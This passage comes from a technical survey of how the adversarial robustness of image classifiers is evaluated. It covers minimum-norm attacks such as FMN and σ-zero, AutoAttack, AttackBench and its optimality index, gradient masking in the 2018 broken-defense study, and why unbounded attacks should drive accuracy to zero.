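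The usual L1 projection shrinks every change by the same amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. For a perturbation of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a budget of 0.6, the amount is 0.15 and the result is (0.45, 0.15, 0). This projection ignores the limits on each coordinate. If the first coordinate can rise by only 0.2, clipping afterward leaves (0.2, 0.15, 0), which uses only 0.35 of the budget. The nearest perturbation that satisfies both constraints is (0.2, 0.3, 0.1), which uses all 0.6. The L1 version of Auto-PGD computes this exact projection.

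L0 makes the problem discrete because it counts how many coordinates change. Projection is easy, since it only requires keeping the k largest changes and setting the others to zero. The hard part is choosing which coordinates to change, because there are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to pick 10 of the 3,072 coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image. The count also gives no useful gradient, since it stays the same when a nonzero change shrinks slightly and drops only when the change reaches zero.

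### The fast minimum-norm attack

Early minimum-norm attacks, including that of Carlini and Wagner, minimize a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. The right weight differs between images, so the attack has to run again for each weight it tries. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces FMN, an attack that doesn't need the weight. FMN takes projected gradient steps inside a ball whose radius ε changes at every iteration, and it works in all four norms.

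FMN uses the margin L, the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is negative when the classifier is wrong. Each iteration does the following:

1. If the current point fools the classifier, save it if it is the closest so far. Then shrink ε to (1 − γ)ε, or to the size of the best perturbation found so far if that is smaller.
2. If it does not, and no earlier point did, set ε to ‖δ‖_p + L/‖∇L‖_q. This is the current perturbation size plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the decision boundary, using the dual norm q.
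3. If it does not, but an earlier point did, grow ε to (1 + γ)ε.
4. Move the point in the direction that lowers L, project it into the ball of radius ε and clip it to [0,1].

The estimate in step 2 is the distance formula for a linear classifier. For the earlier example with a score of 0.8 and an L1 weight norm of 4, FMN's first L-infinity radius would be 0.2, which is the exact distance to the decision boundary when the coordinates have no limits. *HO-FMN* (2024), a follow-up that tunes the attack's settings, describes a version that starts with an infinite radius so that the radius doesn't restrict the first steps.

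Once FMN has found an error, the radius swings above and below the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds. Suppose that smallest radius is 10, the current one is 12 and γ is 0.1. The radius shrinks to 10.8, where the attack still succeeds, and then to 9.72, where it fails. It grows to 10.69, shrinks to 9.62, and so on. FMN gradually lowers γ to 0.0001, which narrows the swings.

On a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, FMN needed 22 queries in L-infinity, 28 in L2 and 48 each in L1 and L0 to get within 10% of the median distance it reached after 1,000. The speed depends on the model, and on an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, the L1 attack needed 631 queries. Against two ordinary ImageNet networks, with 1,000 queries each, FMN matched or beat PGD at every perturbation size tested. At an L2 perturbation size of 0.15, it fooled one of them on 65.8% of images, against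 61.7% for PGD.

An attack's settings can matter more than its design. Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. FMN's median L0 distance was 9 when they chose the best settings for each image, but 33 when they used the same settings for all images. For a competing attack by Brendel and Bethge, which starts from a misclassified point and follows the decision boundary, the median rose from 8 to 152. A curve computed with the same settings for all images would have made the same network look far more robust.

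### A smooth substitute for L0

FMN has no special treatment of L0 beyond keeping the largest changes. The attack in *σ-zero* replaces the count of changed coordinates with a smooth function that has a gradient:

Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, almost a full count, and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. The attack divides the sum by d, adds a loss that is zero when the classifier is wrong and at least 1 when it is right, and minimizes the total. The divided sum is always below 1, so any point that fools the classifier has a lower total than any point that doesn't, and the attack needs no weight to balance the two goals.

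Minimizing the smooth sum alone tends to leave small changes on every coordinate, and each one counts toward the L0 norm. After each step, the attack zeroes every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3. If the current point fools the classifier, the attack raises the threshold to make the perturbation sparser; otherwise it lowers it. Over 1,000 iterations, it keeps the successful perturbation with the fewest changed coordinates.

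On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist L1 perturbations, the median distance was 32 features with σ-zero and 52 with FMN. Brendel and Bethge's attack reached 34 but took 12 times as long. Fixed-budget L0 attacks need a separate run for each perturbation size, so *σ-zero* ran each of them at 24, 50 and 100 features. With early stopping at the given budget, the σ-zero attack had the higher success rate in 17 of 18 configurations.

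### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to remove the need to tune attacks for each model. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as an error if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- APGD with a second loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes, for 100 steps each.
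- FAB, the minimum-norm attack from their 2019 paper, also aimed at nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

APGD is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. The first step has size 2ε, so the attack begins by exploring the whole permitted region. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved then. After halving, it restarts from the best point found.

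The second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids a weakness of cross-entropy. If a classifier multiplies all its scores by a large constant, its predictions stay the same, but its probability for the true class approaches 1 and the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero. DLR divides the gap between the true class and the best wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying the scores doesn't change the loss. The targeted version in AutoAttack uses a similar ratio. On one CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 0.031, APGD left accuracy at 79.7% with cross-entropy and at 41.2% with the targeted ratio.

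Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 published models whose predictions involve no randomness. It found a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13. The results for a CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang show why the ensemble needs to combine attacks image by image. Run separately, the four attacks left accuracies of 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2%, an average of 47%, but the model classified only 29.4% of the images correctly under all four. The original paper had reported 58.6%.

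AutoAttack tests one perturbation budget per run, so tracing a curve requires a separate run at every budget. The RobustBench leaderboard uses one budget per norm. The number of queries varies between models because later attacks skip images that earlier ones have broken. In tests by Scionis and colleagues at the L2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack averaged 195 queries per image on a model with an accuracy of zero and 7,566 on one with an accuracy of 77.1%.

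### AttackBench and the Attack Optimality Index

Papers that introduce new attacks usually report that they beat older ones, but the comparisons use different models, budgets and numbers of queries. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to test 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. A wrapper around each model counts the queries. After 2,000, it returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can't make further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, because many implementations return only their last point, which may be worse.

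AttackBench scores an attack on its whole curve. For each image it takes the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark has found, which gives the best known curve for the model. It then measures how far an attack's own curve lies above this one. Scionis and colleagues call the score the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

AOI = (ρ(0) · ε_min − A) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − A*)

Here ρ(0) is clean accuracy, and ε_min is the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε_min, and A* is the area under the best known curve over the same range. The score is 1 for an attack that matches the best known distance on every image and 0 for one that never succeeds within ε_min.

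For the ten images with an area of 6.2, clean accuracy is 0.8 and the curve reaches zero at 20, so the product ρ(0) · ε_min is 16. An attack that finds a distance of 10 instead of 6 for one image, and is exact on the others, has an area of 6.6. Its AOI is (16 − 6.6)/(16 − 6.2) = 0.959. The index compares attacks only with one another, so it can't account for smaller adversarial perturbations that all of them miss.

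The best kind of attack depended on the norm. On CIFAR-10, the minimum-norm attack σ-zero had the highest average score in L0, at 98.4%, ahead of FMN, another minimum-norm attack, at 85.3%. In L-infinity, the top four were all fixed-budget attacks combined with the search over ε, and targeted APGD scored highest at 97.6%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so combining several can still lower the accuracy curve.

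Different implementations of the same attack gave very different results:

- The L1 score of APGD on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% with the original code but about 26% with the version in the ART library. ART made five random starts instead of one and used up its queries before it could try smaller budgets.
- On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2% in L2 and 39.1% in L-infinity, against 95.9% and 97.0% for the version in the library AdvLib. The original used cross-entropy, and AdvLib used the DLR loss.
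- Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack computed the gradients of two scores separately, which took two backward passes instead of one.
- Foolbox's L0 version of FMN crashed during projection, and the original code of Brendel and Bethge's attack crashed if any image in a batch lacked a misclassified starting point.

The search on ε runs efficiently only if fixed-budget attacks can use a different ε for each image in a batch, and only AdvLib allowed this. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a short summary of the benchmark, advises practitioners to audit an attack's code before using it to judge a model.

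### Ensembles built for the whole curve

If no single attack is best on every image, an evaluator must decide how to divide a limited number of queries among several. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automated this choice, but only for a single perturbation budget ε. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended the idea to whole curves in all four norms, using only minimum-norm attacks.

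The pool has seven attacks, including FMN, σ-zero and a new minimum-norm version of APGD, which keeps APGD's steps and progress checks but adjusts the radius for each image as FMN does. Most of the attacks can run from up to five random starting points, and all of them can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. A greedy procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the option with the largest gain in average AOI per additional query. It saves the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each ensemble extends the previous one, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue if the result is unclear.

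The best division of queries depends on the norm. With 12,000 queries in total, the L0 ensemble uses 8,500 for σ-zero, 3,200 for PDPGD (which handles perturbation size and misclassification in separate updates) and 300 for FMN. The L1 ensemble uses 9,000 for the new version of APGD. The L-infinity ensemble uses 7,500 for the new APGD, 3,500 for PDPGD and 1,000 for FMN.

Scionis and colleagues used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model and norm. They built the ensembles on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. The average AOI on the two groups never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points, so the ensembles didn't overfit the models used to build them. The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 test models, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The reference budgets for ImageNet are 40 in L1, 3 in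 L2 and 4/255 in L-infinity.

| Norm | Models where the ensemble's AOI is at least as high | Models where its accuracy at the reference budget is at least as low | Mean difference in accuracy at the reference budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

In L2, the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the reference budget on all 13 models. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model where AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3% and the 12,000-query ensemble reduced it to 15.5%. In L-infinity, AutoAttack stayed slightly ahead at the reference budget with fewer queries. On one ImageNet model, it reduced accuracy to 32.2% with an average of 3,244 queries, while the ensemble reduced it to 33.1% with 12,000. AutoAttack has no L0 version to compare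 with, but the 12,000-query L0 ensemble had an AOI between 98.1% and 99.8% on every test model.

The AOI comparison somewhat favors the new ensembles because the best known curves come from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, and because AutoAttack's curves are straight lines between ten budgets. The accuracies at the reference budget have neither problem, but they support only the narrower conclusion that the ensembles are stronger in L2, usually stronger in L1 and about equal in L-infinity. AutoAttack still takes less computation when an evaluator needs only the accuracy at 8/255 in L-infinity, while the ensemble needs only one run of 12,000 queries to produce a whole curve.

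AutoAttack also includes the gradient-free Square Attack, whereas every attack in the new ensembles' pool uses gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that relying on gradients makes their results unreliable for defenses with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable components. On one such CIFAR-10 defense, Croce and Hein found that FAB left accuracy unchanged at 79.3%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%.

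## Gradient masking and the 2018 study of broken defenses

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that do exist. It makes gradient attacks fail, which raises the measured robustness curve above the true one. If the gradient-free Square Attack breaks a defense that withstands the gradient-based FAB attack, gradient masking is probably the reason FAB failed.

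Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Its output changes only in jumps, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Adversarial examples computed on a smoothed version of the classifier often still fool the original. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, counts a gradient as useless if it is very small, points in the wrong direction or is too noisy, or if the loss curves far more sharply in some directions than in others.

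Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defense's design. They distinguish it from masking that a model learns during training, for example when its learned weights make the gradients point the wrong way.

### An attack on a staircase

Suppose a classifier has one input, x, between 0 and 1. It rounds x up to the next multiple of 0.1 to get v, and its answer is right as long as v is below 0.65. The loss is v², which is a step function of x. It is 0.36 for x above 0.5 and up to 0.6, then jumps to 0.49.

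At x = 0.52, v is 0.6 and the classifier is right. Any x above 0.6 gives v = 0.7 or more and a wrong answer, so an adversarial example lies just over 0.08 away. PGD limited to perturbations of 0.1 can't reach it from x, because the slope at 0.52 is zero and so every step has length zero. With a random start between 0.42 and 0.62, PGD has a one in ten chance of starting above 0.6 and succeeding, but otherwise it fails because it can't move from its starting point.

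Without the rounding, the boundary would be at 0.65, which is 0.13 away, and no perturbation within the budget would succeed. The rounding makes the classifier less robust at this input, even though it also makes PGD fail.

Goodfellow describes placing a staircase function with 255 steps, h(x) = ceil(255x)/255, in front of a network. The pixel values of an 8-bit image are already multiples of 1/255, so the function leaves the image unchanged. The network gives every 8-bit image the same label as before and has the same 8-bit adversarial examples, but its gradient is now zero almost everywhere. CLEVER uses sampled gradients to estimate a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distance, so it would rate the network as highly robust.

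### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

**Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect gradients caused by numerical errors or by operations with no useful derivative, such as rounding and JPEG compression. Athalye and colleagues attack such defenses with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defense in the forward pass but replaces the operation with a similar smooth one in the backward pass. If the operation roughly returns its input, the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1.

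On the staircase, BPDA treats v as if it were x. The slope of v² at v = 0.6 is 1.2, so the attack increases x. Two steps of 0.05 take it from 0.52 to 0.62, where the classifier is wrong. The gradient is only approximate, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The replacement should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another.

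**Stochastic gradients** arise when a defense makes random choices, such as how to resize an image. A gradient computed for one set of choices may be wrong for the next. The remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws t:

∇E[L(t(x))] = E[∇L(t(x))]

The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average loss, so the attacker looks for a perturbation that works for most draws. Averaging 10 independent draws reduces the noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The attacker has to know the distribution of the random choices but doesn't need to predict the choices themselves.

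**Vanishing and exploding gradients** occur when a defense runs a long computation before classifying, such as an optimization loop that cleans the image. The backward pass multiplies together the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 100 steps scales the gradient by 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, and if each scales it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. An attacker can get around this by writing the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and then searching over z without differentiating through the loop.

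### Nine defenses from ICLR 2018

The 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted 13 papers on defenses. Athalye and colleagues studied the nine that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. They first reproduced each paper's claims with its original attacks. They then designed stronger attacks within each paper's threat model and showed the results to the defenses' authors. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks circumvented six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially.

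| Defense | Method | Gradient problem | Data set and budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each coordinate into a string of bits | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 in L-infinity | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | Detects attacks from distances to neighboring inputs | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 in L-infinity | 5% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches, among others | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet, 0.005 in L2 | 0% |
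| Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) | Randomly switches off neurons | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 in L-infinity | 0% |
| Randomization | Randomly resizes and pads the image | Stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 in L-infinity | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward more probable ones | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 in L-infinity | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, 0.005 in L2 | 55% |
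| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Trains on PGD examples | None found | CIFAR-10, 0.031 in L-infinity | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on examples made for an earlier model | None found | CIFAR-10, 0.015 in L-infinity | 15% |

The L2 budgets are root-mean-square values. Some of the papers also combined their defense with adversarial training, but the table gives results for the defense alone.

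Several of the original evaluations had ruled out the attacks that later worked. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" reported 32.8% accuracy on images that the classifier had originally got right, and dismissed an attack over more random choices as computationally impossible. EOT reduced that accuracy to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times out of ten. "PixelDefend" claimed 46% accuracy and argued that vanishing gradients and the amount of computation needed made an end-to-end attack impractical. BPDA avoided differentiating through the defense and reduced accuracy to 9%.

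It is less clear whether Defense-GAN was broken. It uses a generative network trained to produce images of digits, and replaces each input with the closest image that the network can generate. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the network can generate, which a perfect version of the defense would leave unchanged. They succeeded on every image, with a mean distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. But the real defense finds the closest image only approximately, and its errors stopped these examples from working. A separate attack with BPDA succeeded 45% of the time, which gives the 55% accuracy in the table.

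*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) corrects the SAP result. It reports that a flaw in the reimplementation of SAP weakened the defense, and that the original attack does not work on a correct version. A repaired attack reduces accuracy to 0.1%, so the defense is still broken.

Both defenses without obfuscated gradients use adversarial training. The new attacks did not weaken the claim of Mądry and colleagues, whose network kept 47% accuracy, slightly above the 45.8% they had measured themselves. Their evaluation had already included every test for masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The attacks did not weaken the claim for cascade adversarial training either, but its developers had claimed only 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015, where the network of Mądry and colleagues keeps more than 70%.

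### Thermometer encoding

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) wanted to make networks less linear, because Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed linearity for adversarial examples. Their defense compares each input coordinate with a series of thresholds and records a 1 for each threshold the coordinate exceeds and a 0 for the rest. With ten levels, 0.66 exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6, so its code is 1111110000. A small change in the coordinate either leaves the code unchanged or flips a bit, so the code has no useful derivative.

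PGD can't work on such a network directly, so the developers built their own iterative attack, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA). The attack represents each coordinate as a weighted mixture of the codes that coordinate could take within the perturbation budget. Gradient steps adjust the weights, and at the end the attack picks the code with the largest weight for each coordinate.

Under LS-PGA with a budget of 0.031, the encoding seemed to raise an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from about 2% to 50%. An adversarially trained network with the encoding seemed to reach 79%, compared with 50% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues then attacked both encoded networks with BPDA, replacing each threshold with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and to 30% with it.

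The stronger attack, BPDA, reversed the order of the curves at this budget. The encoded and adversarially trained network was almost 30 points above plain adversarial training under LS-PGA but well below it under BPDA. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained on examples from LS-PGA, a fairly weak attack, and so could not adapt to a stronger one. The encoding made adversarial training worse because it weakened the attack used to generate the training examples.

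An attack at a smaller budget also shows that the original 50% was too high. BPDA reduced the accuracy of the encoded network without adversarial training to 1% at 0.015. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so it is at most 1% at 0.031, even without an attack at that budget.

A workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* plots MNIST accuracy at increasing perturbation budgets for networks trained with a budget of 0.3. The networks with the encoding were extremely robust up to 0.3 but collapsed just beyond it, while those without it kept some of their robustness. The developers considered this collapse a weakness of their approach. Such a bend does not by itself indicate gradient masking, because Risse and colleagues also found a change of slope near the training budget of a network without the encoding. The plot also relied on the LS-PGA attack for the encoded networks, so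 it can't show how much of their robustness below 0.3 was real.

### Masking without a defense

Ordinary networks can have masked gradients too. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, tested undefended networks. One cause was a loss so close to zero that its gradient was lost to rounding, a problem the DLR loss avoids. Another was that perturbing an image changes which paths through the network carry a gradient. A ReLU passes on a gradient only when its input is positive, and max pooling does so only through the largest value in a group. In one network, a one-step attack at 8/255 switched about 8% of the ReLUs and 21% of the max-pooling units, so the gradient at the original image no longer described the network at the perturbed one.

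Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for the near-zero loss by aiming the attack at the second most likely class. They replaced the switches with smooth functions on the backward pass, as in BPDA. On a small CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation size of 4/255, the two corrections together lowered accuracy under PGD from 6.3% to 0.07%. They lowered accuracy under the one-step attack from 28.7% to 6.9%, so much of the apparent resistance to that attack came from poor gradients.

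*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found the same numerical problem in classifiers that read marks on ballots. These models often gave one of the two classes a probability of exactly 1, which left the attacks with zero gradients. A modified DLR loss solved the problem.

Masking remains a problem for current defenses. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, gives the example of diffusion-based purification, which uses an image generator to clean inputs before classification. Evaluations of such defenses had computed incorrect gradients through the generator. *Auto-ART* concludes that no single procedure yet detects masking across deterministic, randomized, multimodal and agentic systems.

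### Warning signs from comparing attacks

An evaluator can often detect gradient masking without understanding its cause by comparing attacks whose relative strength is predictable. Athalye and colleagues list three such comparisons and two signs that appear when the evaluator increases the perturbation size.

An iterative attack should find at least as many errors as a one-step attack with the same budget. If it finds fewer, it is probably stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

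A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box attack, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and more. A common black-box method is the transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on a different network and tries them on the target. If these work better than examples computed on the target itself, the target's gradients are misleading.

If random sampling of 100,000 or more points within the perturbation limit finds an adversarial example that a gradient attack missed, the gradient attack is not working properly.

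The workshop results for *Thermometer Encoding* already showed the first two signs. SVHN, one of its data sets, contains photographs of house numbers. The transferred examples below come from an adversarially trained network that does not use the encoding.

| Encoded network | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, LS-PGA | Accuracy, transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 48.5% | 50.5% | 57.0% |
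| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 81.0% | 79.2% | 68.0% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | not reported | 94.8% | 48.7% |

On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the one-step attack beat LS-PGA by two points, but transferred examples were weaker than both. On the adversarially trained network, LS-PGA beat the one-step attack, but transferred examples beat both. An evaluator who compared LS-PGA with only one of the other two attacks would have missed the problem in one of the networks. The SVHN result is the clearest, since transferred examples reduced accuracy to about half the level that LS-PGA did.

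Papernot and colleagues had used transfer attacks in this way two years earlier. They trained a substitute network on labels obtained from the target, then used the fast gradient sign method to generate adversarial examples from each network. Against a target adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 0.15, direct attacks of size 0.4 succeeded 43% of the time and transferred ones 71%. When the training budget was 0.3, direct attacks succeeded 30% of the time and transferred ones 10%. They concluded that training against very small perturbations had masked the gradients, while training against larger ones had made the network more robust to the transfer attack.

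An attack that ignores part of a defense can provide a similar comparison. The developers of LID had tried to fool the classifier and the detector together but never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and computed examples that the classifier misclassified with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

*Keep It Real* (2025) used another test on a defense that compresses images before classifying them. Replacing the gradient of the compression step with random noise made little difference to the attack, which suggests that the real gradient carried little useful information.

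Any of these signs is strong evidence that an attack is failing, but their absence is weaker evidence that the gradients are sound. This is because a transfer attack may fail when the substitute network is too different from the target, and a one-step attack may fail for the same reason an iterative one does. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, found that transferred examples had almost no effect while white-box attacks were very effective. It treats this as evidence against obfuscated gradients, but leaves evaluation with adaptive attacks and the full AutoAttack ensemble to future work.

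## Why a working attack must drive accuracy to zero

Athalye and colleagues list two more signs of a failing attack: it does not succeed on every image when the perturbation budget is unlimited, and its success rate does not rise as the budget grows. The unlimited budget makes a good test because the evaluator knows the right answer in advance. At a budget of 1 in L-infinity, an attacker may turn any image into any other, so robust accuracy is zero for any classifier that uses more than one label. At 8/255, nobody knows the exact robust accuracy of a large network.

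### The argument

1. Every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, so a large enough budget lets an attacker replace any image with any other.
2. If a classifier labels one image "cat" and another "dog", at least one of those labels is wrong for any given test image.
3. Every test image therefore has an adversarial example within the budget, and robust accuracy is zero.
4. An attack that leaves accuracy above zero at this budget has missed adversarial examples that exist.

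Suppose an attacker replaces a test image of a ship with a photograph that the classifier labels "dog". Robust accuracy is measured against the original class, "ship", so "dog" counts as an error. Carlini and colleagues note that an unbounded attack can succeed this way even if it finds nothing subtler. The swap needs no gradients, and an evaluator could do it with two stored images that the classifier labels differently. An attack that fails with unbounded perturbations therefore performs worse than this simple swap.

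The argument doesn't depend on the network's architecture or training. It also covers a defense that rejects suspicious inputs, as long as the defense accepts some images with each of two labels. For targeted attacks, it holds for any target class that the classifier assigns to at least one image.

### Classifiers that stay above zero

The argument requires a classifier that outputs at least two labels. No attack can lower the accuracy of the earlier classifier that always answers "cat", so its true robustness curve on CIFAR-10 is a flat line at 10%, or chance level. Athalye and colleagues' claim that any classifier should have 0% robustness under unbounded distortion is therefore slightly too strong.

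Clean accuracy makes this exception easy to rule out. A constant classifier's clean accuracy equals the share of the one class it predicts, so a classifier whose clean accuracy is above the largest class's share must predict at least two labels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so any clean accuracy above 10% is enough.

A harder case is a classifier that labels one obscure pattern of pixels "dog" and everything else "cat". Its true accuracy at the full budget is zero, but an attack would have almost no chance of finding the pattern, so the measured accuracy would be 10%. This problem doesn't arise with a network that gives several labels to ordinary test images, because those images are the adversarial examples.

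Randomness can also keep accuracy above zero, even when a defense doesn't simply guess. Most randomized defenses give labels that depend on the image, so the swap still works, but not always perfectly. A defense that labels the substituted photograph "dog" in 95% of its random draws could still label it "ship" in up to 5% of them.

### Budgets for a 32 × 32 color image

The CIFAR-10 sweep ends at the full budgets of 1 in L-infinity, √3,072 ≈ 55.4 in L2, and 3,072 in both L1 and L0. At these budgets, robust accuracy must be exactly zero.

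Half of each budget is enough to limit robust accuracy to at most 10%. Every coordinate is within 0.5 of the value 0.5, so a uniform gray image is within 0.5 of every image in L-infinity distance. Its L2 distance from any image is at most √(3,072 × 0.5²) ≈ 27.7, and its L1 distance is at most 3,072 × 0.5 = 1,536. The classifier must give the gray image some label. If that label is "frog", the gray image is an adversarial example for every image that doesn't show a frog. Only the frog images, a tenth of the images, can still be classified correctly under attack.

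Turning an image gray can change every coordinate, so the L0 limit needs a different argument. Suppose we combine the top half of one image with the bottom half of an image from a different class. The hybrid differs from each original in at most 1,536 coordinates, and whatever label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. Two images from different classes therefore can't both stay correctly classified under every change of up to 1,536 coordinates, so all the images that do must belong to a single class.

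| Measure | Budget at which accuracy is at most one class's share | Budget at which accuracy is zero | Zero-accuracy budget as a multiple of AutoAttack's usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.5 | 1 | 32 |
| L2 | 27.7 | 55.4 | 111 |
| L1 | 1,536 | 3,072 | 256 |
| L0 | 1,536 | 3,072 | no standard budget |

These budgets hold for any classifier with at least two labels. In practice, accuracy reaches zero at much smaller perturbations, partly because photographs of different classes are closer together than an all-black and an all-white image.

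The limits can refute a claim without an experiment. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) examines a published defense whose evaluation reported an attack success rate of at most 30% at an L-infinity budget of 2.0. No two images differ by more than 1 in this norm, so that budget is twice what an attacker needs to replace any image with any other. The paper calls the result "completely impossible". Its attack, with a budget of 0.25, reduced accuracy to 0% on each of 100 models trained with the defense.

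### Why the target is zero and not chance

An attack that only destroys the information in an image leaves the classifier guessing. Suppose someone replaces every test image with noise unrelated to the original, and the classifier gives label k to a share q_k of the noise images. With ten equally frequent classes, its accuracy is

Σ (1/10) · q_k = 1/10

because the shares q_k add up to 1. The result is 10% even if the classifier strongly prefers some labels.

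An attacker who knows the true class can push accuracy below chance, to zero, by changing each image until the classifier mislabels it, for example by labeling a frog "truck". If accuracy levels off near chance, the attack may be damaging the images without pushing them toward a wrong label.

The checklist of Carlini and colleagues seems to set both targets. Under one item, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing at "high" distortion. Under another, the curve should extend until attacks reach 100% success. The first item applies to budgets large enough to make images unrecognizable, which depend on the data. Carlini and colleagues observe that people can often still read an MNIST digit under L-infinity noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing on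 a data set with equally frequent classes. The second item applies to an unbounded attack, which has to succeed on every image. An evaluator whose curve has reached chance level should therefore keep raising the budget.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran PGD without its projection step on 25 CIFAR-10 networks and expected 0% accuracy because an attacker can turn any image gray by setting every pixel to 0.5. That argument supports only a limit of 10%, which is chance level, but the swap argument shows that 0% was the right expectation. The attack reduced 24 of the networks to 0%, while the other, trained with a defense called Adversarial Interpolation, kept 4%. The remaining 4% shows that the attack failed on that network, although an evaluator looking for chance level would have accepted the result.

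Chance level is an even weaker target when the classes differ in size. One data set in *Busting the Paper Ballot* contains 35,429 blank and 7,250 filled ballot bubbles. If a classifier labels uniform gray "blank", replacing every image with gray still leaves its accuracy at 83%.

### Networks that read ballot marks

*Busting the Paper Ballot* tests undefended classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble. It attacks each network on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that the network had classified correctly, so accuracy starts at 100% and random guessing would score 50%.

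One of the attacks was the momentum iterative method (MIM), which resembles PGD but carries over part of its direction from earlier steps. With the cross-entropy loss, MIM left a ResNet-20 network with 16.6% accuracy at a budget of 255/255. This is far below chance, but the attack still missed an adversarial example for one image in six. Accuracy was also 16.6% at every smaller budget tested, down to 4/255.

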